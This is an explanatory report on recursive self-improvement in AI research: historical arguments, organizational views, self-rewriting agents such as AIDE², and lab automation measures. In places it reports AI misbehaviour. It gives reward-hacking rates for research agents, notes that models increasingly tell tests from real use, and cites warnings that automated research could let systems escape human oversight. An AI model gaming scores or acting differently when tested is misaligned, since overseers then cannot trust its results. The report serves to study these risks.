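# Recursive Improvement in Combined Human and AI Research Organizations

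## How AI is used to build AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write software, run experiments and repair the computing systems that the research depends on. Handing this work over to AI is called AI research automation, or AI R&D automation. It creates a feedback loop, because a more capable model can do more research, which can produce a more capable model. An older name for such a loop is recursive self-improvement (RSI).

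The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought experts together in July 2025 to discuss how much of AI research machines could take over. According to the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the experts agreed that leading companies already use their own AI systems to speed up their research. They disagreed about how far this will go, and much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how AI research works.

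### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is built on a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets the weights automatically. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. The model's abilities are therefore stored in billions of weights, and an engineer would learn little about them from reading the training program.

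The work starts with research ideas, such as a different arrangement of the network or a better rule for adjusting the weights. Researchers usually test an idea on small models first because full-sized training runs are too expensive to use on untested ideas. One common experiment is the ablation, in which they remove or replace a single component, retrain the model and measure the effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports a series of ablations on small language models, comparing how much computation each version needed to reach the same score. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold individually. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total improvement of about 22-fold, but combining the changes produced about eightfold. Because gains can overlap, researchers also need to test changes together.

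Ideas that survive go into a production sequence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes. Developers first collect and clean a large body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model gradually learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

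Post-training prepares the base model for use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic or human grader rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answer. For work that is harder to check, laboratories buy ready-made practice settings called environments. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, the purchase of a foreign company with borrowed money. A supplier hires an expert in such deals to build a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy thousands of environments like this.

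Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, and they also test for dangerous abilities. Test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evaluation gap.

Engineers then combine the model with other components, such as filters, web access and software that lets it plan and use tools. A model equipped in this way to pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent. Developers then put the finished system into use, which is called deployment, and continue to monitor and update it. A company can also deploy a system internally, where its staff use the new model in the research that will produce the next one. Most accounts of deployment focus on customers, and outsiders know little about internal use because developers publish little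 about it.

### What computing power and algorithms contribute

Compute, or computing power, refers to both the chips and the amount of calculation done on them. More compute allows a larger model, more training data or more experiments. An algorithmic improvement is a change in method that achieves the same performance with less compute. Researchers express its size as a compute-equivalent gain. With a gain of 4, a training run using the new method matches the old method's performance with a quarter of the compute. More generally, if the old method uses an amount C, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that scale.

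A 2024 estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues used as their starting point, put the efficiency gain from better language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Yearly rates are much less certain. For two generations of Meta's Llama models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of four- to eightfold a year, depending on the generation and the method of estimation. The widest error range runs from no gain to tenfold.

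Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the value of a new idea in AI research depends on how much compute is available. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more compute to reach. They estimate that 88% of the historical gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to transformers, and a better division of compute between the size of the model and the quantity of data. Their largest test models had only 29 million weights, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. If they are right, the same idea produces a larger gain for a laboratory with more chips, and small experiments may understate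 the value of the most important ideas. A model that produces good ideas quickly would still need a great deal of compute to find out which of them are good.

Before 2025, most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of it has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

### The intelligence explosion and the seed AI

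The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published the classic argument for recursive improvement in 1965, before any of this machinery existed. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

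The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not settle how much better the new one will be, or how much harder the next step will be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this as a question about the return on investment when a system uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. If each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, the process dies out. Better returns could produce something like ordinary economic growth, but faster, and much better ones could produce runaway growth. Yudkowsky leaned towards large returns, partly because human history offers no fair comparison. People reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing for thousands of years, but they could never use them to get larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could buy more hardware or improve its own methods.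 This difference is a reason to distrust forecasts based on human progress, but it does not by itself establish how large the returns would be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI" for the best-known version of the idea. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. The program might start with very little intelligence. Its programmers would need to get the starting conditions right, and after many rounds of rewriting it would match or surpass human ability. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still treats software as the thing that improves, and examines how limits on computation would affect it.

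Neural networks are a poor fit for the idea of a seed AI, which would find its own intelligence in its source code and could edit it there. A present-day model's abilities lie in its weights, and the usual way to get a much better model is to train another. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates two cases on this basis. In "easy" RSI, AIs replace human researchers and develop a better AI, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. In "hard" RSI, a model redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. The poster thinks the hard case may be impossible with neural networks, while the easy one extends what companies already do. One reply objected that even the easy case comes in degrees, since part of the loop is already running when a coding model writes most of the code used to improve it.

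### What laboratories do now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026 that agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An OpenAI employee told Scribner for *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

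This process differs from the seed AI both in the amount of human help and in that the model doing the work is not changed by it. The model contributes code, data and test results to a successor, but these have no effect until people decide to use them, find the chips for a training run and approve the resulting model. Each of those steps can increase the gain, delay it or lose it.

People can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there, because they define the term differently. The institute reserves it for full automation, where the process needs no human intervention, and Scribner uses it in the same way. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies count any contribution from AI to the improvement of models, while others mean AI that pursues that goal entirely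 on its own. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that under a looser definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

This report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to mean a process in which gains in AI capability increase the ability to produce further gains, whether or not people take part. It calls the institute's stricter case "full automation". "AI research automation" means only delegating research work to AI, which can happen without recursion. If a model saves every programmer in a company an hour a day, that is research automation, but it becomes recursive only if they spend that time building a successor that raises research productivity further. A process that involves people at every step can meet that test, and a fully automated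 one could run into difficulties that grow faster than its abilities.

A research system is the people, models, computing power, tests and procedures that together produce the next model. The successor model is the model that this system trains and puts to use. A research agent is a model that carries out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as code and experiments.

### Why it counts as a catastrophic risk

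The AI Security Institute warns that automation could bring forward capabilities with harmful uses, such as those needed for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that it could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and needs three months to test it for dangerous abilities and deal with what it finds. If automation cuts the interval between models to two months, which wouldn't require an intelligence explosion, and testing still takes three, each model will have a successor before anyone knows whether it is safe.

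Testing was already difficult when development was slower. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

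The rest of the danger comes from each generation of AI shaping the next. The institute points out that this influence grows as AI does a larger share of the work. Developers already routinely use some of the methods involved. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on the reasoning of its R1 model. Models can also write training data, and a model that designs practice tasks or grades the answers influences what its successor learns to do. A fault that nobody noticed in one model could then reach the next through material that people have no time to read.

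*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research institute GovAI, warns that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, but a company can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Each better generation of AI would enlarge that workforce again. Society would then have little time to prepare for engineered pandemics or attacks on infrastructure, people might exercise almost no oversight of the research, and superintelligent systems could permanently escape human control. Alan Chan wrote the paper with many co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies are automating AI research. The paper calls the evidence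 for an intelligence explosion preliminary, and the AI Security Institute sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

In Good's argument, and even more so in the seed AI, a machine improves its own line of machines, so it is clear what to monitor. In a laboratory, this is less clear. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. A model cannot produce its successor without chips, tests and the people who decide what to train, so the "self" could be the whole organization rather than the model alone. If so, how does that change the way the feedback works, and what it would take to measure or restrain it?

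## Whether the model, the laboratory or the field is what improves

### The case for the organization

Improving a model takes several parts of a laboratory working together. A person or a model has an idea, and the laboratory then needs code, data, chips and a test that can distinguish a real gain from chance. The effect of each contribution depends on the others. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements overlapped when combined, and that the most important ones were worth more at larger scale. When a model suggests a change and the next model is better, there is often no way to tell how much of the gain to credit to the first model.

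No part of the research system, including the model, can produce a successor alone, so the feedback loop seems to close only at the level of the whole system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) bases its mathematics on this view, modeling an entire research and development system instead of a single agent.

Several such loops may run at once. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, point out that AI can also speed up its own development by selecting or creating training data for the next generation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the strength of each loop depends on the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If a 10% better model produces 8% more useful code, and that extra code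 makes the next models improve 2% faster, the elasticities are 0.8 and 0.25, and their product is 0.2. If the laboratory's testing were so overloaded that extra code made no difference, the second elasticity and the product would both be zero, however well the model could program.

The argument does not fully support the conclusion that the organization is what improves. A successor model needs many parts, but smaller improvement loops could run inside the laboratory without producing one. One part could also account for nearly all the change. If the chips, tests and staff stayed the same for years while only the model got better, saying that the organization was improving would be true but less useful than saying that the model was.

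### Tools that improve tools

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, began working on self-improving organizations in the 1950s. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), he wrote that an organization's abilities depend on a tool system and a human system, which consisted of people, their training and their ways of working. He thought that nobody could redesign something so large in one pass, and that the two systems would therefore have to develop together.

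Engelbart divided an organization's work into three activities. A is its ordinary business, B improves A, and C improves B. In a company that sells a chatbot, A would be running the chatbot, B would be developing the next model, and C would be improving how the company develops models. An investment in A gives a single boost. An investment in B raises the rate at which A improves, and an investment in C allows that rate to increase faster. Engelbart compared the effects of B and C to the first and second derivatives of a curve. He also wanted the improvers to use their own products, so that better tools would help them make even better ones, and he called this bootstrapping.

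On this account, the best investment is in an ability that all three activities need. Engelbart chose the ability to develop, integrate and apply knowledge. Language models fit that description better than anything he had, since one model can answer customers, write code for its successor and help redesign the tests.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky used Engelbart's team as a test case when they argued about self-improving AI on a shared blog in 2008. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that develops tools for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this plan than anyone else he knew of. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, and its stated purpose was to build tools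 for building tools. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which build up across a large community of makers and users. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with growth spread over an economy. He counted only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the world's economic growth rate.

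Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak for two reasons. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of the work, such as cutting and pasting text, but most of the effort of writing went on inside people's heads, so an expected 20% gain in productivity might really be 2%. The team also depended on progress made elsewhere. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought that a tool that was itself a mind could escape both limits, because it could take over more and more of the work that outsiders now do. According to the debate's published summary, Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

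A modern laboratory is much larger than the "brain in a box in a basement" that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2011 and much smaller than an economy, so it fits neither picture well. The history of its methods also gives each side some support. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes produced most of the historical gain in efficiency, which favours Yudkowsky's belief in a few large insights. But Google researchers published the more famous of the two, the transformer, in 2017, and their competitors adopted it, which is the kind of sharing Hanson had in mind.

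Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, also places the improvement outside any single machine. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, described AI technologies improving recursively across distributed systems rather than within one opaque agent. He gives examples in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. For each new type of neural network, researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting its weights during training. Software such as Theano automated this work, which let many more people build neural networks. Better ways of choosing training settings often needed about a tenth of the computation required to try every combination. Each tool saves some work, and people combine the tools into longer automated workflows. No tool has to be generally intelligent, because coordinating the tools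 can also be automated.

Drexler is convincing about how automation enters research, but his examples don't establish that the gains compound. Yudkowsky's example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, shows why. An optimizing compiler run on its own source code might become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't help it find further improvements. The software that replaced hand-derived formulas may have been the same kind of one-time gain. Drexler answers that many of today's tools are AI systems, and the research they speed up also improves them. His essay doesn't measure whether that feedback is strong enough for the gains to compound.

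### One improvement at four scales

In *Four views of AI automation*, Paleka distinguishes four levels at which people look for acceleration: the model, the researcher, the laboratory and the economy. The same progress can look very different at each level. Suppose a new model learns to diagnose crashed training runs, a job that used to take much of the engineers' time. The figures below are invented.

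| View | What to measure | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How much the model can do unaided | It diagnoses 80% of past crashes, up from 40% for the previous model |
| Researcher | People's productivity at their main tasks | An engineer spends two hours a week on crashes instead of ten |
| Laboratory | How quickly the organization improves its models and its own productivity | Crashes waste 2% of the chips' time instead of 10%, so the same chips do about 9% more useful training |
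| Economy | Total output and the overall pace of progress | No visible change, unless other companies learn the method |

The model's ability doubles, but the laboratory gets only 9% more training. The next model will not necessarily be 9% better or arrive 9% sooner.

Paleka thinks the laboratory is the right level at which to look for recursive improvement. A model's research ability is a limited guide to future models because so much else affects them. A researcher's extra productivity mostly goes into making better models and rarely comes straight back to that researcher. In the economy, productivity eventually pays for more chips, but the effect on AI research is indirect, and slow-moving institutions struggle to organize around future productivity.

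A laboratory, by contrast, can act on what it learns about itself. In the example, it has records of every crash and of how its engineers fixed them. It can train the next model on those records, give the recovered chip time to that training run and move the engineers to whatever is now holding up progress. Individual researchers don't have the authority to do all this, and governments lack the information they would need. This is a good argument that the laboratory controls the loop, but it doesn't establish how fast the loop runs. When Paleka wrote, no public studies had measured acceleration at the level of a laboratory.

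### Objections to the organizational view

Organizations have always improved themselves, and companies used computers to design better computers for decades without an intelligence explosion. One difference with AI is that the product itself can do more of the research. Engelbart's tools took over the typing and left the thinking to people, but research agents now do some of the thinking. A laboratory can also give all its teams an improved model at once, whereas every employee has to learn a new method separately.

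Both are differences of degree and may not yet be large enough to matter in the way the theory requires. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loops can't currently sustain an acceleration by themselves, although the loops appear to be getting stronger. The researchers also warn that AI could improve on research benchmarks without improving at broader work. For now, then, an AI laboratory may differ from other self-improving companies mainly in how quickly its loops could strengthen.

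The choice of boundary is harder to defend. Laboratories buy chips from other companies, hire people trained at universities, read published research and pay for all this with customers' and investors' money. If a laboratory's staff are included because a successor could not be built without them, its chip suppliers seem to belong too, and eventually so does the whole economy.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic about Engelbart offers a way to choose between the model, the laboratory and the field. If a group creates a share *s* of the progress it uses, and its own work improves by *g*, its total progress speeds up by about *s* × *g*. A laboratory that produced 60% of the progress it used would speed up by 30% if its own work improved by 50%. The useful unit to consider is one that creates enough of the progress it uses to receive most of the gain from its own improvements.

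Whether to treat the laboratory or a larger system as the thing that improves depends on how easily ideas spread and on the period being studied. Hanson listed several conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. When ideas leak quickly, the field improves as a unit and each laboratory gets little private benefit from its discoveries. Secrecy has the opposite effect. Over six months, a laboratory works mostly with chips that it already has or has ordered. Over ten years, AI might help to design better chips or attract money for new factories, and this feedback would involve suppliers and investors. The laboratory is therefore usually the best unit for a question about the next model or two, but it is probably too small for a question about the next decade.

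The remaining objection is that as models take over more of the work, people will drop out, perhaps until the organization consists only of the model. Paleka expects something close to this. Laboratories train models to imitate what their staff do, and reinforcement learning also gives models tasks that people never did. Eventually, he writes, Claude will take most of the actions of its maker, Anthropic. Measuring the researcher would then be pointless, and measuring the model would be the same as measuring the laboratory.

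A laboratory without people would still have chips, data, tests and training procedures. If two fully automated laboratories ran identical copies of one model, and one had ten times as many chips, that laboratory could run more experiments and train a larger successor, and it would almost certainly progress faster. The model couldn't explain the difference, because both laboratories would be using the same one. Paleka's prediction is more persuasive as a claim about measurement. If models did all the research, a test of a model's research ability would be a much better guide to the laboratory's pace than it is today, at least among laboratories with similar computing power.

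Drexler doubts that everything will merge into one opaque agent, and thinks current efforts to prevent this will probably be enough. If he is wrong, a single model might control the chips, tests and training. It would still need them to produce a successor, but nobody else would have a say in how it used them.

### Agents that rewrite agents

Some programs already improve programs like themselves, and they are the hardest case for the organizational view. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the original design, the Gödel machine, in 2007. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are usually impractical, so later systems try each change and measure the result. They rewrite the harness, the code that surrounds a language model and controls what it reads, which tools it uses and how it checks its work. They don't change the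 model's weights.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. But the agent could not change the wider procedure for generating new versions. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes in one program, which can rewrite both. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier design, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the version that scores best takes over the job of improving the next one.

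These agents mostly worked on ordinary programming. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to AI research with AIDE², a system that they developed at the company Weco AI. It has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries to raise a measurable score, for example by training a more accurate model. It can see a public score while it works. When it hands in its best solution, AIDE² scores that solution on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores:

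$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here *a* is the agent, *T* is the number of tasks and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the hidden score on task *t*. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a higher grade cannot come from a larger budget.

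AIDE² ran for eight days without human help. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites, so the first run was not a fluke. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the original tasks. This is good evidence that the rewrites made the agent better at research and didn't just raise its score on the selection tests.

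Several of the changes were ones an experienced engineer might have tried. The original agent kept refining whichever solution scored highest. The final version alternates among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also gives the model short summaries of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made the typical prompt between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. On a separate set of tasks, the agent did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The rate fell from 55% to 32%. Nobody had selected for this drop, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which rewrites caused it.

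During those eight days, however, the agent doing the rewriting stayed as Weco's engineers had designed it, while the research agent improved. Srikanth and colleagues call the whole process recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next. Under the stricter definition, which requires a gain to make later gains easier to produce, the main run could not show recursion.

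Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether the improved agent was also better at improving other agents, in what they call the ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps each, and the human-designed agent in charge for another three. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The runs led by the improved agent got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, which might mean that it improves agents faster. But results varied a lot between runs, and more runs would have cost too much, so Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. Nobody has shown that the improved agent is a better improver, though it isn't obviously a worse one.

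The wider literature is slightly more positive. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some systems get better at producing their own updates in limited settings. They found no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates, and they warn that repeated optimization alone does not make a process recursive.

AIDE² counts against the strongest version of the organizational view. It repeatedly improved the harness, an important part of a research system, without a laboratory's staff, so useful loops can be much smaller than a company. However, it did not produce a successor model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes and Google's Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test, and neither model changed during the experiment. People chose the tasks, the hidden data, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite, and these choices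 determined what counted as an improvement.

The final agent is also hard to understand. One of its new rules was supposed to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it had never changed a choice. They don't know which other parts matter and which are left over from earlier rewrites. That makes the agent harder to put into a product, where it would have to work with existing features and computing systems.

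## How research work is divided between people and models

Weco's agents could work alone for eight days because people had already defined what counted as an improvement. Frontier laboratories divide research similarly. Models write much of the code and run many of the experiments, while people choose the problems and decide which results to act on. This division changed quickly during 2026, and most of the evidence about its current state comes from the companies themselves.

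### From an idea to a successor model

Suppose a researcher notices that a laboratory's training data contains many near-identical copies of web pages. Removing the copies might let the next model learn more from the same amount of compute. This invented example follows the process that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes, in which researchers design an improvement, build the means to test it and add it to a core training run if it works. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

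Proposing an experiment means planning it from earlier results, the current model's known weaknesses and a judgement about what is worth the chip time. People still do most of this work. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that coding agents produce, but this probably understates the models' part, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that employees working with capable models come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Researchers are more likely to pick a problem that doesn't matter, such as copies that make up only 1% of the data, than to run out of ideas.

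An agent can then use the plan and the laboratory's existing software to write a program that finds and removes the copies. Models have taken over more of this step than of any other. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared software it runs. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The 80% figure may be too low, because the company can't trace every line to its author and other automatic tools produced some of the rest.

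AI generates 50% of new code at Google, according to an Alphabet figure cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The two companies should not be ranked on these numbers, because Google's figure covers new code at a company with many products besides AI models, and neither percentage measures how closely people directed the work. Code could be 100% AI-written whether an engineer dictated every function or typed a single sentence and approved the result.

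Code can also run without errors and do the wrong thing. For example, the program might delete pages that share only a menu or a legal notice. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it goes in. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website. This is a real gain because very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds too.

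An agent trains two small models, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The experiment needs code, data and chip time, and it produces scores and a long log. Agents have become good at keeping such runs going. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. An experiment can still go wrong without crashing. If nothing replaced the pages the filter removed, the second model would have trained on less text, and the comparison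 would be unfair.

In the analysis, people and models use the scores and logs to judge whether the filter works. Small models vary between training runs, so one good score may be due to chance. A model can calculate the averages and suggest explanations, but Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which results to trust and recognizing a dead end.

People then decide whether to adopt the change, weighing the result against the resources the change would require and against other teams' proposals. They might reject a filter whose benefit would appear only at larger scale, or accept one that duplicates another team's work.

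If the filter is kept, engineers and agents build it into the software that prepares data for the full training run, along with every other accepted change. Bugs do the most damage at this point, because one that appears only at full scale can waste weeks of work on tens of thousands of chips. The run, followed by post-training and tests, produces the successor model. The new model may improve less than the small experiments suggested, or it may fail a safety test and not be used. OpenAI's staff decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

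The loop closes when researchers use the successor in their own tools. This should make their research better or faster, but it doesn't always. If the filter mainly helped the model recall rare facts, customers might notice the difference, but the next round of research would go no faster.

### Anthropic's automation index

Most public data on research automation comes from benchmarks, which Chan and colleagues warn may not reflect how much work companies hand over to models. In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, its R&D Automation Index. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on how agents are monitored and how compute is allocated. The company plans to publish these measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*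 (2026).

The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI can work without people, and it resembles the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of measured work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works entirely on its own | None |
| AL4 | AI leads: it does most of the task from a high-level instruction, and people supervise | 26% |
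| AL3 | AI and people collaborate | About 64–74% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI assists or takes no part | Under 10% |

Anthropic gave the figure for AL4 and reported that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The range for AL3 follows from those two numbers. In February 2026, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these results. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. In such a tree, a broad category such as preparing data might contain a narrower one for removing duplicates. Claude investigated how staff and agents carried out the tasks and how much the AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution.

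Claude graded much of its own contribution. A second copy acting as judge can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but the two may share the same habits, such as believing an agent's report that it succeeded. The written records could also mislead both copies. If an engineer corrected an agent several times but mentioned only the result on Slack, the agent would seem to have led the work. Replacing the judge with a newer model could also change the index even if the work stayed the same.

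This problem also affects several earlier results in *When AI builds itself*, which depended on a Claude judge. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), an outside check of the index would require companies to use a common method and a third party or another company's model to test the judge. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If they rated even a few hundred of the index's tasks by hand, it would be much clearer how far to trust the 26%.

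A biased judge probably can't explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because the index changes only when a task moves from one level to another. If many kinds of work were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all to AL4 at once. Leading 26% of the work also doesn't mean producing 26% of the progress, since a single meeting to choose what to train next might matter more than a thousand bug fixes.

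### Tests of research skill and judgement

Models do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and full training runs have not become 52 times faster. But every model faced the same task, so the improvement between models is informative.

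A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. Anthropic asked them to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. It also comes with a natural score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method is better if it recovers more of the gap between them:

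$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here *P* is the strong model's performance when it learns from the weak one. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23%, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. With the invented scores above, the people would have reached 64.6 points and the agents 79.4.

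The contest was unequal because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people each working a 40-hour week. But at roughly $18,000 of compute, their time cost only about $22.50 an hour, and a laboratory can buy many more such hours if it has the chips. A more serious limitation is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can search for a solution on their own when they have a reliable score, but it doesn't establish that they would have picked a problem worth solving or noticed that their solution would fail at full size.

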